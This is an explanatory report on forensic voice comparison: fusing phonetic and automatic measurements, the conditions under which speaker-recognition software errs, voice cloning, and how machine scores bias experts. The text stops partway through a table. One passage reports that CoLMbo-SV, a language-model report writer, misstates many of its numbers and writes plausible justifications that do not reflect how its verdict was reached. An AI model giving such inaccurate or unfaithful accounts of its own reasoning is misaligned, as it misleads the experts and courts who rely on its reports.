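Mismatch between recordings makes the software less accurate, which should leave more room for another measurement to help, but it can also make that measurement unreliable. A man's vocal tract is much the same size in a relaxed call to a friend and in a police interview, but his pitch and the way he uses his vocal folds can change with emotion, health, background noise and the person he is talking to. Two recordings of the same man may then differ as much in these measurements as recordings of two different men, in which case adding the measurements to the fusion formula does little to improve accuracy.

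In Chan and Wang's tests without the cepstral coefficients, adding voice quality to formants lowered the average Cllr from 0.35 to 0.24 when both recordings were conversations. When one was a conversation and the other an interview two weeks later, Cllr rose from 0.53 to 0.55.

A change of speaking style cannot be the whole explanation. The British recordings also paired an interview with a telephone call, yet voice quality alone had an average Cllr of 0.39, compared with 0.88 for the Australian interviews and conversations from the same session. The British test used almost twice as much vowel material, and its two tasks may have led the men to speak more similarly. Laboratories can't assume that a benefit found in one collection of recordings will appear in another.

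The cepstral systems in the 2017, 2019 and 2024 studies are also of an older type. They used a statistical method from 2000 with about 25 to 32 reference speakers, while developers train current neural systems on thousands. Tomić and colleagues, also at the 2026 conference, tested a current commercial system on 50 Serbian women recorded over a mobile network. When both recordings were in Serbian and the reference speakers were suitable, the system made no errors and had a Cllr of 0.016, which leaves almost no room for phonetic measurements to improve the result.

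The system had more room to improve when the women spoke English in one recording and Serbian in the other. With reference recordings of Serbian-accented English, it missed 36% of same-speaker pairs and had a Cllr of 0.512. Replacing those recordings with the software's own British English reference data lowered Cllr to 0.051 and removed all the misses. This gain was far larger than that from any phonetic measurement in the fusion tests, but a laboratory would have to check in advance that the replacement data suited the case.

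### Word choice

Background noise distorts the sound of a voice but does not change the words the speaker chose. In *Fusing linguistic and acoustic information for automated forensic speaker comparison*, Sergidou, Ypma and colleagues (2024) combined a modern acoustic system with a technique that identifies authors by how often they use common words. They tested the combination on FRIDA, a forensic speech collection, and FISHER, a collection of telephone conversations.

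The researchers combined the acoustic and word analyses in three ways. They trained an algorithm to separate same-speaker from different-speaker pairs using both scores, extended the bell curves used in calibration to two dimensions to allow for any correlation between the scores, and gave the acoustic score to the word analysis as an extra input. Combining the analyses improved Cllr for both collections, for men and women, and across recording conditions. The gains were largest for noisy recordings, including intercepted calls like the one in the drug case.

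This is the clearest evidence that a linguistic feature can add to a modern system, but the method needs enough words. *Forensic speaker recognition*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, describes tests that used word frequencies without acoustic information. The best Cllr was 0.24, and the methods generally worked better on long samples. The 20-second drug call would contain only about 50 or 60 words, too few to show how often the caller normally says "well" or "but".

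Comparing word choice also requires a transcript, and noise that harms the acoustic system makes transcription harder. A caller may choose different words with a customer than with a police officer, just as pitch and voice quality can change with speaking style. In *Lexical features in forensic speaker comparison*, Carne looks beyond single words to habits such as preferred phrases and the way a person conducts a conversation. A speaker may keep some of these habits in both settings.

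Word choice may be most useful when the voice is unreliable. Aggazzotti and Smith (2025) apply authorship methods to speech transcripts because a caller who disguises his voice or uses text-to-speech software may leave only the language to analyse. Fusing the voice and language scores with fixed weights would not suit such a case, since the voice score could strongly support the wrong conclusion.

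### What fused measurements leave out

In these tests, a formula combines the same measurements with the same weights for every pair. A phonetician also considers the conditions of the case, as Durán and colleagues note, and can discount a difference in pitch that traffic noise explains, whereas the formula would give that difference its usual weight.

Measurements averaged over all vowels also hide how a speaker pronounces particular words. A man who says "bath" with a northern English vowel may have the same average formants as one who does not. Chan and Wang expect listening to add more than their measurements did, because it can reveal a speaker's regional and social background, which affects learned speech habits more than anatomy.

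The 2017 study provides some direct evidence that listening and measuring give different results. Adding formants hardly improved the cepstral system. Hughes and colleagues also rated the men's voice quality by ear. Their best fused system had wrongly matched 13 pairs of different men. In eight of these pairs, the ratings differed by at least two points on a four-point scale for some vocal-fold feature, typically because one man had it and the other did not. Two practising forensic experts then analysed the misclassified pairs without knowing the answers and judged all of them correctly, mainly from how the vocal folds vibrated.

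The recordings were of much better quality than most case recordings, and the experts did not judge a comparable set of pairs that the system had classified correctly. Nearly all the pairs they heard were recordings of two different men, so an expert who was too ready to decide that the speakers were different would have done almost as well.

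## Machine errors that an expert could catch

An expert who reviews a machine result can correct an error only if something in the recordings reveals it. Anyone can hear that a caller is whispering, and a trained user knows that the software performs poorly on whispers. A misleading likelihood ratio from a clear recording of an ordinary voice is much harder to notice. In the 2017 formant study, someone had already picked out the software's errors for the two experts, whereas an expert in casework has one result and does not know whether it is an error.

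### Whispering, disguise and accents

*Automatic speaker recognition with variation across vocal conditions* (Hughes, Wormald and colleagues, 2023) tested which changes of voice mislead the software. Six male phoneticians read the same text in 17 different ways, including whispering, pinching their noses, imitating other accents and holding a pen between their teeth. They did this in three sessions at least a week apart, in a room without echo, so that little changed except the voice. The researchers used VOCALISE, a neural system common in forensic laboratories, to compare the recordings, and calibrated it on normal speech from 20 other men.

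When both recordings contained the same kind of voice, the system separated the speakers very well. The table shows the Cllr when one recording contained a normal voice and the other an altered one.

| Altered voice | Cllr |
|---|---|
| Whisper | above 2 |
| High pitch; lowered larynx | above 1 |
| Pen between the teeth; pinched nose; tongue pulled back; tongue tip curled back | 0.5 to 1 |
| Imitated accents; fast speech; low pitch; monotone; breathy or creaky voice | below 0.5 |

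A phonetician could have predicted most of this. Lowering the larynx lengthens the vocal tract and shifts the whole spectrum, which the software measures. Imitating an accent changes particular vowels and consonants but leaves the rest of the speech mostly unchanged.

High pitch is harder to judge. The man who raised his pitch the most had the worst results, but he had also raised his larynx, which shortens the vocal tract. Two others said they had tried to raise their pitch with the vocal folds alone. Among the speakers other than the first man, there was no clear link between the rise in pitch and the Cllr. A pitch measurement alone is therefore a poor warning sign, and the reviewer also has to hear how the speaker produced the high voice.

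Altered voices mostly lowered the likelihood ratios, so same-speaker pairs wrongly seemed to be different speakers, while different-speaker pairs received even stronger support for the right answer. If the drug caller whispered, the software would be more likely to clear a guilty suspect than to incriminate an innocent one. An expert who hears the whisper knows that a low ratio is unreliable, but not what the correct ratio would have been. Calibrating with whispered speech would probably remove much of the error.

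The software coped well with imitated accents, but OSAC's guide treats two different regional accents as powerful evidence of two speakers. An expert could therefore overrule a correct result because a suspect put on a convincing accent. Few suspects can imitate accents as well as a phonetician, and six men are too few to give reliable error rates, but the experiment shows that a difference obvious to the ear can have little effect on the software.

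### Difficult speakers and difficult recordings

A few speakers in a test account for most of the errors. Hughes, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring individual speaker behaviour within a forensic automatic speaker recognition system*, measured this with mobile phone calls by 48 British men and 46 British women, each of whom had made at least three calls on different days. They kept only recordings with more than 30 seconds of speech, little noise and hardly any distortion. VOCALISE had an equal error rate of about 3% for each sex, but even with these recordings, about 15% of the speakers had a Cllr above 0.2, and three or four of each sex had values of around 0.5 or higher.

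The researchers then removed one class of speech sounds at a time and compared the effect with removing the same amount of speech at random. For most people, removing the vowels hurt the software's performance most. For the worst speakers, which sounds the software had made little difference, and for four men it performed better without the vowels. Hughes and colleagues hope to turn this into a measure that flags difficult speakers in advance. Pitch and voice quality did not predict who would be difficult, although voice quality clearly separated some of the difficult speakers from other people.

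One man had a Cllr above 1.2, mainly because of a single recording. He was talking to his mother in that call and to someone of his own age in the other two. The researchers could hear that his speech was very different in the call to his mother, and they used background information to rule out a mislabelled file. A reviewer who listened to this recording might well have made the same error as the software and taken him for someone else. Knowing whom he was talking to could have helped, though it is only a possible explanation for the difference.

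In *Variability in performance across four generations of automatic speaker recognition systems* (2025), Harrington, Hughes and colleagues looked more closely at the same 48 men. The software separated 38 of them perfectly from everyone else. Eight of the other ten had three recordings each. For each of these eight men, the low same-speaker ratios came from one recording that did not match the other two well, although those two matched each other.

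All eight problem recordings differed noticeably from the same man's other recordings. Harrington and colleagues noted various combinations of background noise, distance from the microphone, weakened frequency bands, changes in voice quality and greater vocal effort. These findings are encouraging for expert review, but the analysis was preliminary and started from recordings that had already caused errors. Recordings that the software handled well may differ in many of the same ways. Without knowing how often they do, an expert cannot tell how strongly a noisy background or a raised voice points to an error.

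The finding suggests that a laboratory with several recordings of the suspect could compare them with one another before it compares the case recordings. The same man is speaking in all of them, so a low ratio between two of them suggests that the software handles at least one poorly. This check does not help if the questioned call is the unusual recording.

Neither of the remaining two men had a problematic recording. For each, most of the different-speaker results that overlapped with his same-speaker results came from comparisons with one other man (three of four for the first, eight of nine for the second). All of these results wrongly favoured a match. When the researchers listened, they found some similarity between the voices themselves. This kind of error is the most dangerous for an innocent suspect, and a reviewer may notice nothing odd.

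Typical voices may be especially prone to wrong matches. In the 2017 study, Hughes and colleagues reported that nine of the 13 wrong matches involved one or both of two men whose vocal tract settings were typical of the group. Across all the test speakers, however, having a typical voice was only slightly linked to weak or wrong results.

### What newer software has changed

Harrington and colleagues ran the calls through four generations of software to see whether progress had solved the problem for difficult speakers.

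| Type of software | Introduced | Equal error rate | Cllr | Men separated perfectly, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMM-UBM (statistical) | early 2000s | 44.5% | 0.97 | 1 |
| i-vector (statistical) | early 2010s | 23.5% | 0.67 | 13 |
| x-vector (neural) | 2018 | 3.0% | 0.13 | 38 |
| ECAPA-TDNN (neural) | 2020 | 7.0% | 0.27 | 33 |

The first neural system improved enormously on older software, so error patterns found in that software may no longer be relevant. But the men who were difficult for one generation of systems tended to be difficult for the next, and their order of difficulty was much the same for both neural systems, so running a second neural system is a weak check on the first.

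The newest system did not perform best, although the same type had beaten older software on the landline-and-interview benchmark. Harrington and colleagues suspect that the narrow frequency range of telephone speech limited its performance. At IAFPA 2026, Kelly and Alexander of Oxford Wave Research, the company behind VOCALISE, compared the x-vector system with three newer types on British recordings. The x-vector system kept up with all three in comparisons involving telephone speech, but the newer systems, particularly ReDimNet, did better with microphone recordings and in a collection of mixed conditions. Their developers had trained them on YouTube recordings of people who may not have consented to this use, which Kelly and Alexander consider a practical and ethical problem for forensic laboratories.

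Even the best current systems make many errors under difficult conditions. *OpenSVBench* (Shangguan, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested 18 publicly available systems on more than nine million comparisons in 11 groups of conditions. The best system had an average equal error rate of 9.96%, although a system of the same type has reached 0.14% on a standard benchmark. The five leading systems had error rates of about 26% to 27% when the two recordings came from different genres of media speech, and about 20% to 22% when they differed in accent or dialect. The imitated accents had done little harm, but recordings in these groups may also differ in channel, style or noise, so accent may not be the only cause. *OpenSVBench* also tested the systems without adapting them to each condition, so a laboratory that prepares its system for a case should do better.

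### Signs before the comparison and doubts after it

Before the software produces a score, an expert can tell whether a speaker is whispering, how many seconds of speech a recording contains and which language is spoken. These observations apply whichever result the software gives. A laboratory can also set limits in advance for rejecting recordings, apply them to its test recordings and measure how much the errors fall.

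Expert review needs its own tests because the same warning sign, such as short or overlapping speech, can go with different error rates in different recordings. Shangguan and colleagues found that with three seconds of speech, the average error rate across the 18 systems was 4.7% in one collection and 15.6% in another. When other people talked over the speaker, the rate rose from 4.8% with light overlap to 17.6% with heavy overlap in one set of meetings, and from 14.8% to 30.0% in another.

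People may also miss audible problems. Vanroose-Peer reported at IAFPA on an experiment in which 118 untrained listeners heard clips of about 15 seconds. Some clips contained one to three seconds of a second person's speech, as happens when an examiner attributes part of a phone call to the wrong speaker. The listeners could not reliably tell these mixed clips from single-speaker clips. When the two voices were very similar, listeners were more likely to judge a mixed clip to be one speaker than a clip that really was. Phoneticians might do better, but the experiment casts doubt on casual listening as a way to check editing.

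A doubt that arises only after a surprising result is harder to interpret. The best-known evidence supporting such doubts comes from the i-vector era. In *What are we missing with i-vectors?* (Gonzalez-Rodriguez, Gil and colleagues, 2014), two experienced phoneticians examined 18 pairs of different speakers that the software had wrongly matched. They found marked differences in every pair, in features such as voice quality, rhythm, intonation and pronunciation. Some differences were highly incompatible with a single speaker, while others could have been one person's variation between sessions.

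Each of the 18 pairs came from two different speakers, so the test cannot show how often the phoneticians would have found such differences between two recordings of one person. Yang and colleagues point out that one speaker's range can overlap with another's.

A reviewer who finds most of the software's errors can still make the results worse overall by doubting too many correct ones. Suppose the software gives misleading results in 30 of 1,000 comparisons, and a phonetician finds a suspicious difference in 27 of those 30 but also in 30% of the 970 correct results, which is 291 comparisons. Only about one suspicion in twelve would be justified. Overruling the software each time would correct 27 misleading results but overturn 291 correct ones.

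Experts who look for problems only after surprising results are also more likely to catch errors in one direction than the other. If the police are confident that the suspect made the drug call, only a low likelihood ratio will seem surprising. The expert will look for noise, disguise or vocal effort to explain it, and may correct a false exclusion, but would not search the same way after a false match. An expert who notes the noise before seeing the score has to take it into account whether the score is high or low.

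Signs noted in advance are therefore safer to act on, but some serious errors will reach the expert without any warning. The recordings of the difficult speakers in Hughes and colleagues' study had already passed the usual checks.

### Cloned voices

Voice cloning can cause an error that the usual two hypotheses, that the speaker is the suspect or that it is someone else, do not cover. Text-to-speech tools read typed text in a copied voice, and voice conversion tools make one person's speech sound like another's. If somebody used a clone of the suspect's voice in a drug call, the software could correctly find a close match, and the court could still wrongly conclude that the suspect made the call.

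Gerlach, Sagasti and Alexander reported at IAFPA 2026 on clones made with Qwen3-TTS, a free tool that works offline and has no safeguards against misuse. For each of seven British English speakers, they gave the tool one real recording as a model, and it produced copies of the speaker's other recordings with the same words. For the speaker whose results they showed in detail, VOCALISE gave heavily overlapping scores to clones and real recordings. The first four formants also overlapped substantially, so a formant analysis would have wrongly confirmed the software's result. The results are preliminary, and all three researchers work for the company that makes VOCALISE and a clone detector.

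Other software and other clones gave mixed results. Roegner, Werner and Braun made 60 clones of one German man's voice, half with a commercial tool and half with an open-source one, and tested them on Phonexia's forensic system. The system rejected all the commercial clones and 90% of the open-source ones when each was compared with a single real recording. When four real recordings were combined, it rejected only half of the commercial clones and none of the open-source ones. Averaging several known recordings, as in the Australian call-centre case, normally makes a comparison more reliable, but here it seems to have made the system more likely to accept clones. One man's voice is too little to generalise from.

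Untrained listeners don't offer much protection against cloned voices either. Otero-Gonzalez and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people's accuracy in spotting clones was close to chance. Lo taught 20 people the voices of four women and then played them real and converted speech. They recognised the woman in 40% of the real samples, and correctly answered that none of the four was speaking in 30% of the converted ones. In a test with 212 listeners, McVean found that a converted voice was more convincing if the source speaker shared the target's dialect or had a similar voice quality.

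A phonetician can also check for specific pronunciation errors in cloned speech. Gibb-Reid, Wormald and Hughes used one commercial service to clone 16 speakers with accents from southern England, Yorkshire, Scotland and Hong Kong. Voice conversion largely kept the input speaker's pronunciation. Text-to-speech came closer to the real speakers' pronunciation but shifted it towards a standard accent. For example, the Yorkshire speakers used the same vowel in "trap" and "bath", but their clones used different vowels. If the suspect were from Yorkshire, a southern "bath" in the questioned call would be worth investigating even if the speaker recognition score were very high. However, this sign depends on the cloning tool, and a forger with the suspect's accent could avoid it by using voice conversion.

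Speaker comparison does not test whether a machine produced the speech. Gerlach and colleagues recommend adding a separate detection step to the forensic analysis for this. Detectors have weaknesses too, as Otero-Gonzalez and colleagues found when they tested a neural detector and 54 listeners on 80 Spanish and Japanese clips. Combining the detector with the listeners worked better than using either alone, but the combination still had a Cllr of 0.71. It would rank a randomly chosen clone as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real clip about 84% of the time.

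Detectors can also mistake real speech for a clone. Sagasti, Kelly and Alexander used an AI tool to remove the echo from 24 real recordings, without changing the speaker or the words. In the measurements that detectors rely on, the cleaned recordings fell between the real ones and the clones. An examiner should therefore run the detector on the original file before any enhancement, and find out whether a phone or an app has already processed the sound. The Metropolitan Police and the University of York are developing a method that combines phonetic analysis, signal processing and automatic detection. Bartle and colleagues, who are working on it, wrote in 2026 that forensic experts had no established, validated framework for such questions.

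### Explanations produced by the software

A reviewer would find errors more easily if the software showed what its score was based on. *CoLMbo-SV* (Baali, Bisht and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares two recordings and writes a report in the style of a forensic phonetician, ending with a verdict. A neural network represents each voice as an embedding, and a separate program takes 18 measurements of each recording, including pitch, formants, breathiness and noise. A language model writes the report from the embeddings and measurements.

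The verdicts had an equal error rate of 0.99% on a standard benchmark, compared with 0.34% for the neural network alone. In a test with 600 pairs, 82% of the numbers in the reports matched the measurements. A report contained about 100 numbers, so around 18 were typically wrong, and only 0.2% of the reports had no wrong numbers. A number counted as correct if it was close enough to a measurement, so a value assigned to the wrong recording might pass.

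A phonetician can catch misreported measurements by measuring the recordings again. In one example, an earlier version of the system, which received the measurements in compressed form, reported average pitches of 111.2 and 206.2 Hz when the real values were 146.4 and 356.1 Hz. The final version reported both values exactly.

Even when a report's measurements are correct, they do not explain the verdict. Baali and colleagues estimated which properties of each pair of voices most influenced the written verdict. The reports covered 52.3% of the three most influential properties for their own pair, and almost as many (49.6%) of the top three for a different pair chosen at random. Telling the language model which properties had mattered made no difference, and 79% of the reports covered exactly the same properties as before. The reports also discussed the timing of consonants such as "p" and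 "t", which the embedding hardly captured.

The training partly explains this. CoLMbo-SV learned from example reports that another language model had written from the measurements after being told whether the speakers were the same. It therefore learned to write a plausible justification for an answer without any information about how a system had reached it. If CoLMbo-SV reports that two men have a similar pitch, an expert can confirm the similarity but cannot infer that the verdict depended on it. Baali and colleagues warn against using the system in legal settings unless qualified phoneticians inspect its analysis. That inspection could reveal a wrong measurement, but a verdict could be wrong even if every measurement in the report was right.

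Developers can instead build the explanation into the calculation. *PhiNet* (2026) describes a system that shows how much each speech sound contributed to the decision. If a match rested mostly on a few vowels, a phonetician could listen to them and check whether noise, an editing mistake or another speaker had affected them. The phonetician would still have to judge whether the similarity was unusual among people with the caller's accent.

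## How seeing the machine's result changes an expert's judgement

Suppose the software compares the drug call with the police interview and gives a likelihood ratio of 2,000, and a phonetician sees this number before listening. Traffic noise partly masks the caller's vowel in "bath", which could be northern or southern. A phonetician who expects a match may hear it as the suspect's vowel. If the number had been 1/2,000, the same phonetician might have heard the other vowel.

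Seeing the machine's result can also lead an expert to shorten the examination. A phonetician who normally spends ten hours on a comparison might stop after four because the remaining work seems unlikely to change the answer. Psychologists call both effects automation bias. Contextual bias occurs when information unrelated to the voices, such as a confession, affects the analysis.

Experts can also reject a valid result because it conflicts with their own impression. A phonetician who notices a different voice quality in the two recordings may dismiss a high likelihood ratio, even though the difference arose because the suspect had a cold on the day of the interview.

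If the software is usually right, a less accurate expert will be right more often by moving towards its answer. But a court may then treat the expert's agreement as independent evidence, even though much of that agreement comes from seeing the software's result.

### What is known about voices

No published experiment appears to have compared forensic phoneticians' judgements of recordings with and without a machine score. None of the 50 talks and posters at IAFPA's 2026 conference has a title on the subject, although the programme included a roundtable on checking procedures.

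The closest voice experiments tested people other than forensic experts. In the first courtroom study, lay listeners who saw the software's likelihood ratios did better than those who only listened, but none had a lower Cllr than the software. The Brno team suspected that its listeners rejected the software's scores too readily, although its most accurate listener had started from the score each time.

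Researchers have discussed contextual bias in voice work more than they have tested it. In *Cognitive bias in forensic speech science*, Rhodes gives several reasons why phoneticians may be especially prone to it. People recognise voices in daily life, so an analyst may form an impression early and then look for support for it. Investigators tend to filter out voices that sound very different, which may lead analysts to expect matches. In the UK, the known recording is often a police interview, so it is hard to keep case details from the analyst. Rhodes asked practitioners to complete a questionnaire on how they manage bias, but the results do not appear to be public.

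The best available figures come from Gold and French's second survey, in which only 36.4% of respondents had any procedure to shield analysts from biasing information. Two said they received other evidence from the case, two received the suspect's previous convictions or charges, and one received the police officer's opinion because the standard submission form asked for it. Laboratories can't withhold everything, since an analyst may need to know the suspect's age or how much time passed between the recordings.

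Checks by a colleague were common but rarely independent. Among respondents whose conclusions were subject to a check, 16% said both people did a full analysis. For 52%, the checker reached a conclusion from the first analyst's findings, and for another 16% the checker saw the first conclusion beforehand. Respondents said any disagreement was typically one step on the scale of conclusions, which is weak reassurance if the checker starts from a colleague's findings. Gold and French did not report whether users of automatic speaker recognition analysed the voices before or after seeing its result.

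### Fingerprint examiners and ranked lists

Fingerprint examiners have worked with machine results for much longer. Software searches a database for prints that resemble a mark from a crime scene and returns a list of candidates ranked by similarity, usually with scores. An examiner then compares each candidate with the mark. The psychologist Itiel Dror and his collaborators tested the effect of these lists and published the main experiment in 2012. The full account is in Dror and Wertheim (2011), *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*.

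Researchers slipped test lists into the routine work of 23 qualified fingerprint examiners, who did not know they were taking part in a study. In the first experiment, each examiner compared 160 fingermarks of medium or low quality, each with a list of 10 or 20 candidates. About half of the lists contained the true match, which the researchers placed at or near the top or bottom. The examiners had to reach a conclusion on every candidate, which gave 55,200 comparisons.

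The position of the true match did not significantly affect how often examiners missed it. They missed it in 26.2% of cases when it was at the top of the list and 26.3% when it was at the bottom, with slightly higher rates in between. But they spent longer on the match when it was at the top, and quick comparisons were more often wrong, particularly when the match was further down. This fits the idea that people examine less carefully when they expect to find nothing, although Dror and Wertheim caution that they found only a correlation between time and errors.

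Examiners made 49 wrong identifications, mostly of one of the first two candidates in the list. In 37 of them, the examiner had marked more than one match in the same list, perhaps by clicking the wrong button, but the other 12 also clustered near the top. The ranking may not be the only cause, because the prints near the top were also those the software had rated most similar to the mark. Dror and Wertheim reply that some of these errors happened when the true match was further down the same list. That only partly answers the objection, because a close lookalike can mislead an examiner whatever else is in the list.

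In one of two further experiments, shuffling the candidates raised the odds of missing the true match by about half, and false identifications were again concentrated near the top of the list. In the other, neither the order of the candidates nor the position of the match had an overall effect on misses. Changing the spread of the scores had no overall effect on misses in either experiment. A likelihood ratio for one suspect is more like a score than a place in a list, so the study gives only limited support for the concern that a number alone will change a phonetician's conclusion.

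### Faces with the answer on display

Face-matching experiments come closer to a voice comparison, because people judge one pair at a time. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), 343 volunteers judged 12 difficult pairs of photographs on a seven-point scale from "different people" to "same person". One group saw no labels. The others saw each pair with a label giving the supposed decision of a computer or another person. Half of these volunteers saw a given pair labelled "same" and the other half saw it labelled "different", so the labels contained no information about the correct answer.

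Howard and colleagues used two measures to find out whether volunteers looked less carefully or merely leaned towards the label:

sensitivity (d′) = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of same-person pairs that people judge "same", and the false alarm rate is the share of different-person pairs that they judge "same". The function z converts each rate to a position on a standard bell curve. Sensitivity falls if people become worse at telling the two kinds of pair apart. The criterion falls if they need less evidence to answer "same".

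| Label shown | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels shifted the volunteers' criterion but did not significantly change their sensitivity. Ratings differed by an average of 0.39 points between the two labels. The volunteers apparently examined the faces just as well as before, then leaned towards the answer they had seen. More of them distrusted other people's ability to identify faces than distrusted a computer's, yet labels from either source had the same effect. A colleague's conclusion may therefore bias a second examiner as much as a machine's result.

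In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) first had 99 participants judge 84 pairs of faces alone. The participants then judged another 84 pairs, and 53 of the participants also saw a simulated system's answers for these. The researchers truthfully told those 53 that the system was 97.6% accurate (two errors in 84 pairs) and asked them to correct it when they thought it was wrong.

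The participants who saw the system's answers improved from 75.5% to 83.5% correct, while the control group stayed at about 75%. They still averaged about 14 errors, while the system made two. At most two of their errors can have come from following the system, so on average they overruled it at least 12 times when it was right. They also tended to follow it when it was wrong. On the pairs it got wrong, their accuracy fell by 15 percentage points for different-person pairs and 5 points for same-person pairs, although these figures come from only four pairs.

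In another version, the system also displayed a similarity score, and accuracy rose from 76.2% to 86.6%. In all five of Carragher and Hancock's experiments, people improved with help from an accurate system but did worse than the system alone, even when it made errors only on pairs that people usually found easy. Participants therefore relied on it too much on some pairs and too little on others in the same session. Telling experts to trust the software more, or less, would reduce one kind of error and increase the other.

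More recent results suggest that a score can change people's perception without changing their decisions. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 149 people a photograph of a perpetrator alongside photographs of three other people, presented as candidates, and randomly assigned the candidates scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants gave the candidate with the highest score an average similarity rating of 4.21 out of 7, compared with 3.20 for the one with the lowest, but they picked the three candidates about equally often.

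A second task replaced the scores with background information. Among people who picked someone, 51% chose the candidate described as having convictions for similar crimes. Knowing a suspect's past may therefore bias people more than seeing a score, but the two tasks used different faces, and most participants did badly on an attention check. Stewart and Kukucka cite the fingerprint research as showing that examiners more often matched whichever print was at the top of the list, but Dror and Wertheim's mixed results don't support so firm a conclusion.

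### Combining separate judgements

A laboratory can instead keep the expert's and the machine's judgements separate and combine them afterwards. Phillips and colleagues did this in 2018 with forensic face examiners and algorithms. Intagliata reports in *Computers Go Head-to-Head with Humans on Face Recognition* that the best algorithm was comparable to the best examiners, but that combining human and machine judgements gave the best results.

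Fusion depends on people and software making different errors, but an examiner who sees the software's result first may start to share its errors. In the earlier fusion example, the software's ratio of 20 for the drug call and a listener's independent ratio of 1/4 combined to 5. With prior odds of 1 to 50, the probability that the suspect is the caller is then about 9%. If the listener were instead a phonetician who saw the 20 first, gave doubtful features the benefit of the doubt and arrived at 2, the combined ratio would be 40. The probability would rise to 44% for the same recordings because the software's result would have been counted twice.

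The person's share in the final answer matters as well. Carragher and Hancock's figures allow a rough comparison, assuming that people and the system make independent errors and that their judgements follow bell curves of equal width. The sensitivity of the best combination is then:

combined d′ = √(system's d′² + person's d′²) = √(3.96² + 1.67²) = 4.30

This corresponds to 98.4% correct, compared with 97.6% for the system alone. The gain is less than one pair in 84, because a good formula gives little weight to the less accurate judgement. The participants, who could give their own impression as much weight as they liked, were 83.5% correct.

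The calculation describes an ideal, and fusion fell short of it in the 2025 voice test with regional accents. Keeping judgements separate preserves any independent information the expert has but doesn't add any.

### How far this carries over to phoneticians

The face experiments used untrained volunteers who made many quick judgements, whereas a phonetician has hours to notice an error and has to write down the reasons for a conclusion. Expectation also has little effect on some of the work. Two people who measure the pitch of the same passage with the same settings will get nearly the same value whatever they hope to find. But they can still choose different passages, and they have to judge by ear whether a voice is creaky and decide how much a difference should count. A machine result is most likely to affect these choices and judgements.

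Training does not seem to remove the problem. Stewart and Kukucka cite an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In another study they cite, biasing information affected experienced crime scene investigators as much as students. Neither experiment used a machine score, but both show that experts can respond to information irrelevant to the traces they examine.

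The software's result may influence experts more when the recording is poor. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that an algorithm's decisions influenced people more when masks hid part of the face. Noise and telephone lines also hide part of a voice. If voices behave like faces in this respect, phoneticians would rely on the software most when recordings are noisy, which is also when it is less reliable.

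Phoneticians probably shift their judgement towards a machine result they have seen, as people did in the face experiments, but nobody has measured by how much. Even a small shift can matter, because one step on the ENFSI scale can mean a tenfold difference in the likelihood ratio. Judges and jurors may also rely on machine results, though they rarely analyse the recordings themselves.

### Working without the score

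The simplest safeguard is to finish the human analysis before seeing the software's result. In the drug case, one person could prepare the recordings and remove passages in which the detective describes the evidence. A second could run the software and withhold the result. The phonetician would analyse the call before the interview. Gold and French explain that the known recording is usually longer and clearer, and that hearing it first can lead analysts to find features in the questioned recording that they would otherwise have missed. In their survey, 55.9% of respondents started with the questioned recording and 11.8% with the known one.

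The phonetician then records the findings and a conclusion, including its strength, before seeing the likelihood ratio. If the ratio prompts a second look, the phonetician keeps the original conclusion on file with any revised one and the reason for the change. Stewart and Kukucka recommend this order for face recognition. They acknowledge that it would not necessarily prevent bias, but a sudden change of mind after seeing the score would at least be visible.

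A second phonetician can also repeat the analysis without knowing the software's result or the first conclusion. Foulkes's check of Kirchhübel's test case shows that blind checking is feasible for voices, at least where a colleague is available.

Rhodes also lists a more demanding option, a line-up. The phonetician would receive the call with, for example, five interviews, one with the suspect and four with similar men, without being told which was which. A phonetician inclined to find a match would risk choosing one of the other four, which would expose the error. At ten hours per comparison, this would take about 50 hours. The other interviews would also have to resemble the suspect's in sound quality and subject, or the phonetician could guess which one came from the case.

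The evidence for these safeguards is mostly indirect. A score cannot influence a conclusion that the phonetician recorded before seeing it. People were swayed as much by human labels as by computer labels, which supports hiding the first examiner's conclusion from the second. But Stewart and Kukucka tested only the biases, not their proposed remedies, and Rhodes draws the recommendations from other fields. This evidence does not establish whether phoneticians who record a conclusion before seeing the score reach more accurate final conclusions.

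A laboratory could investigate how seeing the software's result changes an expert's judgement by slipping recordings with known speakers into normal casework, as Dror and Wertheim did with fingerprints. For each pair of recordings, it would compare the phonetician's first conclusion, the software's result and the final conclusion with the right answer. Ordinary cases can show how often experts change their minds after seeing a score, but not whether the change was an improvement, because the true speaker is usually unknown. Each comparison takes so long that several laboratories would have to pool their results to measure how often a change of mind is right.

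## Choosing a review procedure and handling disagreement

Suppose the software compares the drug call with the police interview and produces a likelihood ratio of 200, which supports one speaker. A phonetician who has not seen this result hears slightly different regional accents and reaches a conclusion equivalent to a ratio of 1/10, which supports two speakers. The laboratory can follow one of four procedures, and it would report a different answer to the court under each.

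| Procedure | Likelihood ratio reported | Probability that the suspect is the caller, with prior odds of 1 to 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Report the machine result unadjusted | 200 | 80% |
| Fuse the two with fixed weights | 59 | 54% |
| Analyse separately, then combine (here by multiplying) | 20 | 29% |
| Let the expert overrule the machine | 1/10 | 0.2% |

This example uses fusion weights of 0.9 for the software and 0.3 for the phonetician.

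A laboratory that picks its procedure after seeing the expert's and the algorithm's results can in effect choose which conclusion it reaches. Swofford and Champod (2021), in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, therefore want laboratories to have written, publicly available protocols for resolving conflicts between the two.

### Six levels of algorithm use

Swofford and Champod write mainly about fingerprints, but their scheme also suits voices. They rank procedures by how much the algorithm influences the conclusion.

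| Level | What the expert does | What the algorithm does | What settles a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Forms an opinion | Nothing | No conflict possible |
| 1 | Forms an opinion first | Offers an optional check afterwards | The expert's discretion |
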